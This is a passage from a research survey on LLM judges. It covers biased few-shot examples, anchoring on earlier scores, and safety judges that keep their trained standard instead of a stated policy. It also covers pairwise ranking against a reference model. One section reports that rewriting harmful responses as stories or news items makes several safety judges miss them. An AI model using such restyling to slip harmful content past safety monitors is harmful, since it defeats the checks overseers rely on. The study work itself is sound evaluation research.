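| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than people's on one question set and 19.5 points higher on the other. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. With one "yes" example, those counts were 33 and 30. Three "no" examples did not produce a corresponding fall in the acceptance rate.

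Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so "yes" examples strengthen that tendency and "no" examples only cancel it. This explanation doesn't fit their figures very well. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA. On MSVD-QA, it accepted fewer than people did with one set of examples and more with the other. The researchers did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have shown how close the rejected answers were to being accepted.

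The jump was also measured with only one set of four examples, which differed from the other sets in its question types as well as its verdicts. As a check, Ahmad and colleagues point to runs with a single example, where acceptance averaged 5.1 and 7.4 points higher with "yes" examples than with "no" examples. But they used only two examples of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the "yes" examples gave slightly lower acceptance than one of the "no" examples. The jump is big enough to take seriously, but the test needs to be repeated with several sets of examples and a stronger judge.

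Graded examples could shift the judge in a different direction in a safety suite. In the prompt from *Safety Mid-Training*, "yes" means that the response complied with a harmful request. Mostly "yes" examples would raise the unsafe rate if the judge is copying the most common word, while mostly safe examples would lower it if the judge is copying a favourable attitude. The video experiment can't separate these explanations because "yes" always meant a good answer.

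Designers can easily avoid the problem by using equal numbers of each verdict and averaging the results over several sets of examples. Even with balanced examples, the judge's agreement with people was only fair. Cohen's kappa was between 0.17 and 0.36 across all conditions, compared with about 0.69 between the two human labellers.

### Similar examples and borderline ones

Research on automated marking gives better evidence about which examples to choose, because teachers have already graded thousands of student answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) compared a prompt without examples, one with five graded answers picked at random, and one with the five graded answers most similar to the answer being graded. All the examples were answers to the same question as the one being graded. The table gives GPT-4o's typical error, measured as root mean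 square error, in points out of 100.

| Subject | No examples | Random examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Computer networks | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| School science | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

Random examples reduced the error in every subject, and examples similar to the answer being graded reduced it further. Part of the gain may come from near-duplicates. Students who answer the same short question often write almost the same thing, and the judge can then reuse a teacher's grade without learning much about the grading standard. Responses to a safety suite's prompts vary more, so the closest example might be less useful.

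*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, reports lower accuracy with similar examples than with a fixed set. GPT-4o-mini graded answers on a scale from 0 to 2. When the most similar answers were retrieved as examples, its accuracy was 58 percent in chemistry and 52 percent on a test for mathematics teachers, compared with 69 and 59 percent with the fixed set. An answer can share most of its words with a correct one and still contain the misconception the question was meant to detect.

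Chu and colleagues therefore built GUIDE, a method that favours boundary pairs, which are two answers with very similar embeddings but different grades. A program tests sets of 4 to 16 examples on answers with known grades and prefers sets that produce accurate grades and contain such pairs. A language model also writes a reason for each example's grade, which must explain, for instance, why the answer deserves a 1 and not a 0 or a 2. The program then repeats the search with these reasons included. GUIDE reached an accuracy of 80 percent in chemistry and 71 percent on the teachers' test, and most of its remaining errors were off by one grade.

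Much of this gain comes from the search. A rival method that also searches for accurate sets, but ignores boundaries, reached 76 and 66 percent. The boundary pairs and their reasons together account for the last four or five points. In chemistry, where the test covered roughly 140 answers, four points is about six answers. The result supports OpenAI's advice to choose examples close to the boundary on both sides, and it agrees with the logic of precedent, in which borderline cases settle more than obvious ones. But the effect is modest, the test was small, and the result doesn't show how much the pairs and the reasons each contributed.

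Examples can also change how strict a judge is without much changing its accuracy. Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, had six models mark written answers in a university bioinformatics course and compared their marks with the teaching assistants' on 670 answers. The models were too strict with only a rubric, too generous with only graded examples, and in between with both. Overall accuracy was similar in all three versions, though examples alone worked poorly on hard and open-ended questions, where a few sample answers cannot cover everything students write.

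When a judge model is used to estimate how often responses are unsafe, the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 20 percent of a model's responses are unsafe and two judges are each right 90 percent of the time. If one judge's only errors are marking safe responses as unsafe, it will report a rate of 30 percent, while a judge whose only errors are marking unsafe responses as safe will report 10 percent. A designer who compared only the judges' accuracy would miss this difference.

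### Examples added to a safety grader

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 prompts and the responses to them for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, using four levels from "safe" to "high" for each category. They then built a grader from the definitions and examples that Microsoft publishes for its Azure content filter. The grader was much better at rating prompts than responses, so the researchers added two examples from their own data, one safe and one unsafe, to see whether this would close the gap.

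They measured performance with macro F1. For each level, F1 combines the share of the grader's labels at that level that are right with the share of true cases at that level that the grader finds, giving a score from 0 to 1. Macro F1 averages these scores over the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Each row with added examples is an average over three different pairs.

| Grader | Added examples | Prompts | Responses | Gap |
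|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | 0.655 | 0.363 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | From prompts | 0.669 | 0.377 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | From responses | 0.666 | 0.389 | 0.277 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.745 | 0.356 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5 | From prompts | 0.743 | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 | From responses | 0.735 | 0.379 | 0.356 |

The examples barely narrowed the gap. On the simpler question of whether a response was harmful at all, examples taken from responses lowered DeepSeek's F1 slightly, from 0.352 to 0.304. Some of the gap has little to do with the prompt. Only seven responses had a "high" label, and both graders missed all seven when they had only the published examples. Missing all seven is enough by itself to limit macro F1 to 0.75.

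Hu and colleagues also examined 329 errors the grader made on responses, 233 of which were harmless content it had flagged. Nearly half of the 329 errors involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the rest involved words that sounded alarming out of context. Two examples drawn at random are unlikely to address either problem. Pairing a harmful response with a harmless explanation of the same topic might help more, but this experiment did not include such pairs. The grader may also be applying a standard it learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests this possibility by changing the definition of safety in the prompt.

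### An earlier score for the same text

Judge models often grade a text more than once. A chatbot may revise an answer until it passes, or one program may send its verdict to the next, and the earlier score then stays in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score changes the new one, the way people's estimates change when they see a number beforehand.

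They used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent without being exceptional. Eight judge models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The prompt also described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described it as a revision and gave the number of the attempt and an earlier score.

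The earlier score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it was always below the pass mark and unrelated to the quality of the text. The judges had no way of knowing this. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Of 192,000 attempts, 185,271 gave a valid score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

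| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

All eight judges gave lower scores on average, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Llama-3.1-8B. Acceptance rates rose for two judges, but neither increase was statistically significant. Larger models were not consistently less affected, and the scores of two of the most capable judges changed the most. A small change in scores can still matter if many of them lie near the pass mark. Gemma's mean score fell less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell more.

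Scores fell by about 0.3 on average for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. Describing the text as a revision generally had a smaller effect than giving the full set of details. The third condition added an attempt number as well as a score, so the score may not account for the whole difference.

This evidence is about earlier scores and applies to graded examples only by analogy. The prompt presented the number as the score of an earlier version of the same text, whereas a graded example is a different response with its own grade. Bahník found that, for people, an anchor for one object had no clear effect on the estimate for the next, so an example's score may influence a judge model less than an earlier score for the same text does. None of the 20 texts came from a safety suite, and none of the eight judges is a current model.

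### Presence and value

In people, a higher anchor usually produces a higher estimate. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether this holds for a judge model by giving GPT-4.1 one creative text with an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Without an earlier score, the probability that its grade would begin with a 5 was 93 percent. With any of the four scores, the grade almost certainly began with a 4, with practically no difference between 1.0 and 3.9. The mean grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36.

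The judge is probably reacting to the implied failure of an earlier version, which is the same for all four scores because each is below the pass mark. If the score had been genuine, it would have been weak evidence about the text, but reacting to it is still a mistake for a judge that is supposed to apply a rubric to the text in front of it. The experiment never included a passing score, which might have raised the grade.

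Only one of three Llama models showed a similar pattern, though, and GPT-4.1 itself behaved differently when grading a summary. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the summary's new grade by about 0.27. A straight line fitted to the results gives a grade of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after 3.9, compared with 4.25 when there was no earlier score. A very low earlier score therefore lowered the summary's grade much more than one just below the pass mark, which barely changed it. The test on the creative text could also have missed small changes, because it tracked only the first digit of the grade.

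### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same summary to test two remedies on GPT-4.1. They instructed the judge either to analyse each criterion separately before scoring or to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details.

| Prompt | Mean without an earlier score | Mean with an earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
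| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total shift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by almost half. With the warning, the grade no longer depended on whether the earlier score was high or low, but it was still nearly half a point lower than with no earlier score. Both remedies also raised the grade when there was no earlier score, so a designer who adds such an instruction should check whether the pass mark still represents the same standard.

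The warning worked better on real data that used labels instead of scores. A system for checking marketing messages had classified 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again. Of 222 messages that the system had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent when the prompt omitted the system's label and 11.3 percent when the prompt included it.

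For the other 219 messages, which the system had classified correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18 percent) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label, and 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to that label. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 correct verdicts changed to it. The warning helped less on the 222 messages that needed correcting, where the correction rate still fell from 29.7 to 22.5 percent.

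These messages are the closest the experiment comes to safety grading, since some contained prohibited content. But a warning that helps one judge with three labels may not help another judge, or the same judge with a numerical scale, so designers would have to test it on their own task. For Kapetanovic and colleagues, the direct safeguard is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt. A suite that grades every response once, in a separate call, already does this. If a judge grades many responses in one conversation, the designer can get the same protection by starting a new conversation for each response.

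## When a judge model keeps the standard it learned in training

Starting a new conversation removes earlier verdicts from a judge model's prompt, but not what the judge learned from labelled cases in training. That training can outweigh the written policy. When researchers gave 13 judges a changed definition of safety, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts on one set of prompts, though more than 15 percent should have changed. Such a small shift is puzzling because a random earlier score in the prompt can lower many judges' grades.

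### How labels become a boundary

Developers often make a safety judge by fine-tuning, which means giving an existing language model further training. The model reads a response and assigns a probability to each possible label. A program then compares these probabilities with the label that people chose, typically by calculating a loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct label)

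With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 50 percent and 0.01 if it gave 99 percent. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next case. After thousands of cases, the model gives "unsafe" a high probability for responses that resemble those people labelled unsafe. Nobody can then look up which cases produced a given verdict the way they could in a file of precedents.

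Mazeika and colleagues made HarmBench's judge by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, a general language model. Meta trained its Llama Guard judges to classify prompts and responses under a fixed list of hazards. A user can put a different list in the prompt, but according to *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents a competing judge, the original Llama Guard adapts poorly outside topics related to toxicity.

General-purpose models also learn a standard, even if nobody trains them as judges. Companies train their chatbots on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse, so a chatbot used as a judge probably applies some of its company's standard.

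A different set of labels would have produced a different judge. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0 percent under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. Existing image judges did well under the policy they had been trained on but much worse under unfamiliar ones.

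In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a platform revises its policy. They collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese social network RedNote, and expert moderators sorted them into four risk levels. A policy revision then changed the correct label for 20 percent of the posts. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over the four levels. Precision is the share correctly labeled among posts given a label, and recall is the share correctly labeled among posts that should have that label.

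| Moderator | Precision, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, old policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuned model that also retrieves cases | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Vote among retrieved cases | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The fine-tuned model did only a little better than one still using the old policy. If it had been equally accurate on all posts and had kept every old verdict, its recall would have fallen to about 63 percent. The voting system, CaseLaw, hardly declined. It retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. The researchers applied the new policy by changing the labels in the library, without changing the models.

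This comparison favours CaseLaw, because its library received the new labels and the fine-tuned model had no further training on them. Retraining would presumably have recovered much of the loss. People also had to relabel roughly 8,000 of the library's cases, if the changes were spread evenly. The second row is more informative, because that system could also look up cases in an editable library, but a fine-tuned model made the final decision, and its results fell as far as those of the model without a library. Assuming its library had the new labels too, the model seems to have applied the standard it learned in training rather than the one in the relabelled cases.

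### Harmful content in an unfamiliar style

A judge can also learn features of its training cases that are unrelated to harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 responses, half of them harmful, from the set that Chao and colleagues had used to choose a judge for JailbreakBench. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. Human labels of whether a response was harmful stayed the same after rewriting in at least 99 percent of cases.

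It had a large effect on some of the judges. The table compares the original responses with the stories. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that a judge passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it fails.

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
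| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

HarmBench's judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form, 12 when they were rewritten in a news style, and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate. Perhaps harmful responses in the training data often looked like instructions, and the judges learned to associate that format with harm. This is a guess, because Eiras and colleagues did not examine the training data. With only 50 harmful responses, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

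The errors could distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose that two chatbots each give harmful responses 20 percent of the time, but one tends to answer with stories. At the rates in the table, HarmBench's judge would rate about 35 percent of the plain chatbot's responses unsafe (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.22), compared with 24 percent of the storyteller's (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.14). Such a judge might, for example, mark as safe a new story in which a robber explains how to get past an alarm.

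### Thirteen judges and a changed definition

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, by Alloula, Licini and colleagues, is the fullest test of whether judges follow a stated policy. It covers ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three safety judges (Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard). None of the 13 is among today's strongest models.

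For two of the test sets, the judges had to decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. About half require local knowledge, and the safe ones closely resemble unsafe ones. NovelPrompts has 194 requests in English that mention slang or events too recent for most of the judges' training data. The researchers also used 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests and chatbot responses, where the judge decides whether the response complied.

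Alloula and colleagues distinguish two properties. Sensitivity is how readily a judge changes its verdict when the prompt contains new information about the case, and steerability is how readily it does so when the prompt contains a different safety policy. One formula measures both:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ(original prompt) ≠ ŷᵢ(changed prompt)]

Here N is the number of items and ŷᵢ is the judge's majority verdict on item i over five runs. The bracketed term is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. A high flip rate is good only when the right answers have changed, so the researchers compared each new policy's flip rate with the share of human labels that the policy changed.

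The ordinary definition covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate, and it generally allowed neutral information about these topics. Removing it from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02 on any of the three sets, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with the definition. This is probably because the definition resembles the policies under which companies train their models.

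Removing the policies mattered much more in *LPG* (2026), where three small judges lost 12 to 20 points of accuracy and called almost everything safe. Those policies may have contained rules that a model could not guess from a general idea of harm. Good results on an ordinary policy therefore don't show that the judge is following it.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition in two ways. A mixed version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A strict version counted any mention of the listed topics as unsafe, so even a question about where to find help for self-harm would fail. On the 779 MultilingualPrompts requests, judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts on average, when they should have changed over 15 percent. Accuracy under the new definitions fell by up to 0.15.

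The expected figure assumes that a judge starts with the same verdicts as the human labellers. A judge that was already too strict, and had marked some harmless questions about self-harm as failures, would have fewer verdicts to change under the strict definition. The gap between 5 and 15 percent may therefore exaggerate how rigid the judges are. But this initial strictness can't explain the fall in accuracy, since such a judge should have become more accurate under a stricter policy.

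### The word "unsafe"

To test whether the judges could apply an unfamiliar rule, Alloula and colleagues gave them an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. On 240 short texts about sports and other topics, most judges were more than 95 percent accurate, though Llama Guard and Nemotron did noticeably worse. The researchers then applied the same policy to MultilingualPrompts, where every request should pass because none mentions a ball sport. Most judges passed nearly all of them, but the Claude models still marked 15 to 35 percent as unsafe.

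So most judges can follow a strange rule when it is unrelated to what they learned about safety. They seem to struggle with the more realistic definitions because those conflict with that earlier training. In a further test that supports this explanation, the researchers kept the definitions but removed every reference to safety, and asked the judges to sort requests into classes 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe". Results were about the same under the ordinary definition. Under the changed definitions, steerability more than doubled but stayed below the level it should have reached.

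A judge can change more verdicts without becoming more accurate. The researchers also report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on safe and on unsafe items, for which guessing gives 50 percent. Renaming raised balanced accuracy from 57.5 to 68.1 percent for requests in MultilingualPrompts under the mixed definition. It rose in eight of ten comparisons with changed definitions. But it fell from 68.4 to 49.4 percent when judges assessed requests together with chatbot responses under the strict definition. A designer could try neutral names as an easy remedy, but would have to check the verdicts against human labels.

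### New facts and swapped labels

The judges made better use of explanations that supplied facts they lacked. In one NovelPrompts example, a user asks why people online keep writing "learn Chinese". The phrase is an insult to underperforming athletes, implying that they will end up playing in China. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term or event to each prompt raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10 percent. Cohere's Command A gained 0.19, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations.

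Explanations did not consistently help on MultilingualPrompts, probably because most judges could already interpret the local terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words. This fits the idea that models learn a weaker standard where their training data has fewer cases, though word frequency is only a rough measure of what a model has learned.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also put two to four graded examples in the prompt, either with correct labels or with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. The table shows average F1.

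| Graded examples | MultilingualPrompts | NovelPrompts | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Wrongly labelled examples did no harm on the first two sets, so the judges can't have been relying on the labels to learn the standard. The drop on Sorry-Bench came mainly from a few of the weaker judges. Alloula and colleagues drew their examples evenly from both classes, so even the swapped labels did not favour one verdict. Ahmad and colleagues' judge, by contrast, accepted far more answers when three of its four examples were favourable. The two findings may be compatible, because an uneven mix may push a judge towards the more common verdict even if it learns nothing from the individual cases.

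Sensitivity, steerability and accuracy were largely unrelated across the 13 judges. A designer therefore learns little about whether a judge will follow an unusual policy by picking the one that agrees best with human labels under an ordinary policy.

### Specialised judges and general models

Some evidence suggests that a model trained only to judge safety holds most firmly to the standard it learned. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under the platform's own policy. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in list of hazards and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was built from, reached 0.44 with the same policy.

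Llama Guard was made for chatbot conversations, so some of its errors may come from unfamiliar material. Because people judged only 2.7 percent of the random posts unsafe, the scores depend on fewer than 30 posts. But Llama Guard also did worse than Scout on two larger groups of harmful posts.

*LPG* describes a more direct test, in which researchers took items that broke a policy and deleted only the rule each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36 percent, although its developers designed it for user-written policies.

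Training on several policies may help. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Feng, Ding and colleagues trained judges on 10,939 examples, including pairs in which a change to the policy or the behaviour alters the correct verdict. A model can't get both cases right by memorising one boundary. Piao and colleagues reward their judge for following whichever policy accompanies an image. But training for flexibility does not guarantee accurate verdicts. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, yet it flagged 34 percent of the random Bluesky posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general counterpart.

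### Why the same judge can be rigid and easily moved

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the least steerable of the 13 judges when given a new definition of safety, yet its grades fell furthest in the experiment with random earlier scores. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why judges resist a new definition but are influenced by an earlier score.

A possible explanation is that a small push can move a score without being strong enough to reverse a confident verdict. Suppose that something in the prompt adds 2 to a judge's log-odds of saying "unsafe", where

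log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and p is the probability of that verdict. If p was 40 percent, it rises to 83 percent and the verdict changes. If training had brought p down to 1 percent, the same push raises it only to about 7 percent, and the response still passes. On a five-point scale, by contrast, a push can lower a grade by a fraction of a point whether or not the text crosses the pass mark.

The tasks also differed. In the earlier-score experiment, judges graded the quality of ordinary texts, and safety training presumably teaches a model little about whether a summary deserves a 4 or a 5. Alloula and colleagues asked for yes-or-no verdicts on subjects such as sexual content and self-harm, which companies cover heavily in training. An earlier score is also a hint about one text, whereas a new definition is a general rule that the judge has to apply.

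These explanations are interpretations, and some of the evidence doesn't fit them well. The safe requests in MultilingualPrompts were written to resemble unsafe ones, so judges should have been unsure about many of them and easy to influence. The judges may have been confident and wrong, but confirming that would require the probabilities behind their verdicts.

Judges can also respond strongly to a change in safety policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five judges 200 records of AI agents at work, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one with the same risk categories. Between 32 and 71 percent of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe", the expected direction if the judges were following the policy.

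The choice of cases may account for much of the difference. Weng and colleagues drew on a sample in which half the records were ambiguous, meaning people had labelled them differently under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 records kept that balance, roughly half the verdicts should have changed, so DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many (71 percent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few (32 percent). The lenient policy also only raised the amount of risk needed for a violation, while Alloula and colleagues' mixed definition reversed the treatment of whole topics. The result for their strict definition is harder to explain this way, because that definition also moved a threshold, although to an extreme position.

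Weng and colleagues also found that moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without altering their meaning, changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, showed no such excess. A standard learned in training evidently doesn't keep every judge from reacting to changes in wording that leave the meaning intact.

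### Varying the cases and the policy together

People choosing anchor cases still don't know whether examples can help a judge follow a policy that conflicts with its training. Majumdar and colleagues come close to testing this, but they compared examples and detailed written rules as alternatives. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with Bluesky's full policy and 0.59 with typical past decisions for each kind of violation plus ten safe posts. The two kinds of guidance were about equally useful to that model, but the result doesn't show how a judge performs when it has both, or when the two conflict.

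A better experiment would have one judge assess the same responses under an ordinary policy and a changed one. Under each policy, the judge would assess them without examples, with examples labelled according to the ordinary policy, and with examples labelled according to the changed one. Each set of examples would contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts, so that an uneven mix wouldn't affect the results. People would label every response under both policies, and the responses would include both clear and borderline cases.

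The main result would be the extra effect of combining the changed policy with matching examples:

extra effect = (accuracy with both − accuracy with the policy alone) − (accuracy with the examples alone − accuracy with neither)

All four accuracies would use the labels of the changed policy, and "neither" would mean the ordinary policy without examples. A positive result would mean that examples help more when a written rule accompanies them. If accuracy stayed low even with both, designers would have reason to retrain the judge or to take a vote among the cases, as CaseLaw does. Recording the probability of each verdict and repeating the test with a numerical scale would also show whether judges seem easy to influence in one experiment and rigid in another because examples have small effects that don't overturn confident verdicts.

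## Judging every output against one reference

A designer can have a judge model compare each output with a single example, such as another model's response or a reference answer, rather than apply a general standard. This can make grading cheaper or more accurate, but the results depend heavily on that example. The strongest available model is a poor reference for ranking others, and some capable judges grade less accurately when they can see the correct answer.

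### From win rates to a ranking

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied 22 models on Arena-Hard, a suite of 750 prompts about programming, mathematics, puzzles and creative writing. Judging all 231 pairs of models takes 173,250 comparisons, and using a single reference cuts this to 15,750.

For each prompt, the judge reads two responses and gives one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. The simplest score is the win rate, which counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model that wins on 400 prompts, ties on 100 and loses on 250 has a win rate of (400 + 50) ÷ 750, or 60 percent. Sorting the models by win rate gives the ranking.

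The Bradley-Terry model, a common alternative, estimates a strength s for each model so that

probability that model i beats model j = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

Suppose model A beats the reference 60 percent of the time and model B beats it 75 percent of the time. Their odds against the reference are 1.5 and 3, so B should beat A with odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent of the time, although no judge has compared the two. This prediction assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers B to the reference and the reference to A will also prefer B to A.

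### Why the best model is a bad reference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of the 22 models as the reference in turn. Five judge models made more than 850,000 comparisons in all, enough to compare each reference's ranking with one based on every pair. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B (0.957) and the worst was o3 (0.818). These scores correspond to 5 of the 231 model pairs being in the wrong order with Gemma and 21 with o3. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and the worst reference for all five judges.

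The choice of reference also affected agreement with human rankings, which came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses. The paper's figures for this agreement are inconsistent. Its text and summary table give a gap of 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3, but its detailed results range from 0.324 to 0.581, a gap of 0.26. Across the five judges, the gaps in the summary table range from 0.13 to 0.19 for the full comparison and from 0.18 to 0.31 for human rankings.

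These are differences between the best and worst of 22 references, so they overstate what a designer would usually gain by switching. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the reference matters about as much as the judge, since agreement with people varied by 0.18 between judges when they compared every pair. But they tried 22 references and only five judges, and a range tends to grow with the number of options. Their warning against using the strongest model as the reference is more convincing. Designers often do this, but with DeepSeek-V3 it gave a correlation of 0.82 with the full ranking, compared with an average of 0.90 across all 22 references.

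The correlation is low when the reference model ranks near the top or bottom and higher when it ranks in the middle. On AlpacaEval, where the researchers tested 11 models, the weakest model, Falcon 40B, was the worst reference, with a correlation of 0.600. Two models tied for best at 0.964. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently AlpacaEval's standard reference, came second to last at 0.782.

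### Comparisons that tell two models apart

On about 500 of the 750 Arena-Hard prompts, o3 beat every other model. When two models both lose to o3, the verdicts may not show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore define a reference's informativeness as the share of cases, across all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two models receive different verdicts against it. It was 45 percent for o3 and 61 percent for o3 Mini, the most informative reference. The figure for o3 is higher than the roughly one third of prompts on which it did not beat every other model, because a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts.

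A simplified calculation explains the inverted U. If a share p of the models beat the reference on some prompt and the rest lose, two models picked at random get different verdicts with a probability of about 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50 percent if half the models beat the reference, but only 18 percent if a tenth do. A reference near the middle of the group splits the others most evenly.

Informativeness also determines how many prompts a suite needs. A sign test ignores the prompts on which two models tie and asks whether one model does better on more than half of the rest. Suppose its true share of those prompts is q. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the number of informative prompts must be

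n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − 0.5)]²

For a 55 percent win rate, n is 617. Dividing by informativeness gives the size of the whole suite.

| Win rate to detect | Informative prompts | Total with o3 Mini (61% informative) | Total with o3 (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60 percent win rate with either reference, but not a 55 percent one. Solving the formula for q gives a minimum detectable win rate of about 57 percent with o3 and 56 percent with o3 Mini. A better reference therefore lowers the minimum only slightly, and close competitors remain hard to separate. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses an average over all pairs, and two similar models probably tie more often than that. A test that accounts for how clear each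 win was needs fewer prompts, about 930 instead of 1,143 at average informativeness.

The problem with o3 probably goes beyond wasted comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750. Once there were roughly 600 prompts, the average reference agreed with human rankings about as well as the full comparison did, but the rankings based on o3 stayed far behind. If the only problem were too few informative prompts, adding more should have closed much of that gap.

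### Preferences that go in a circle

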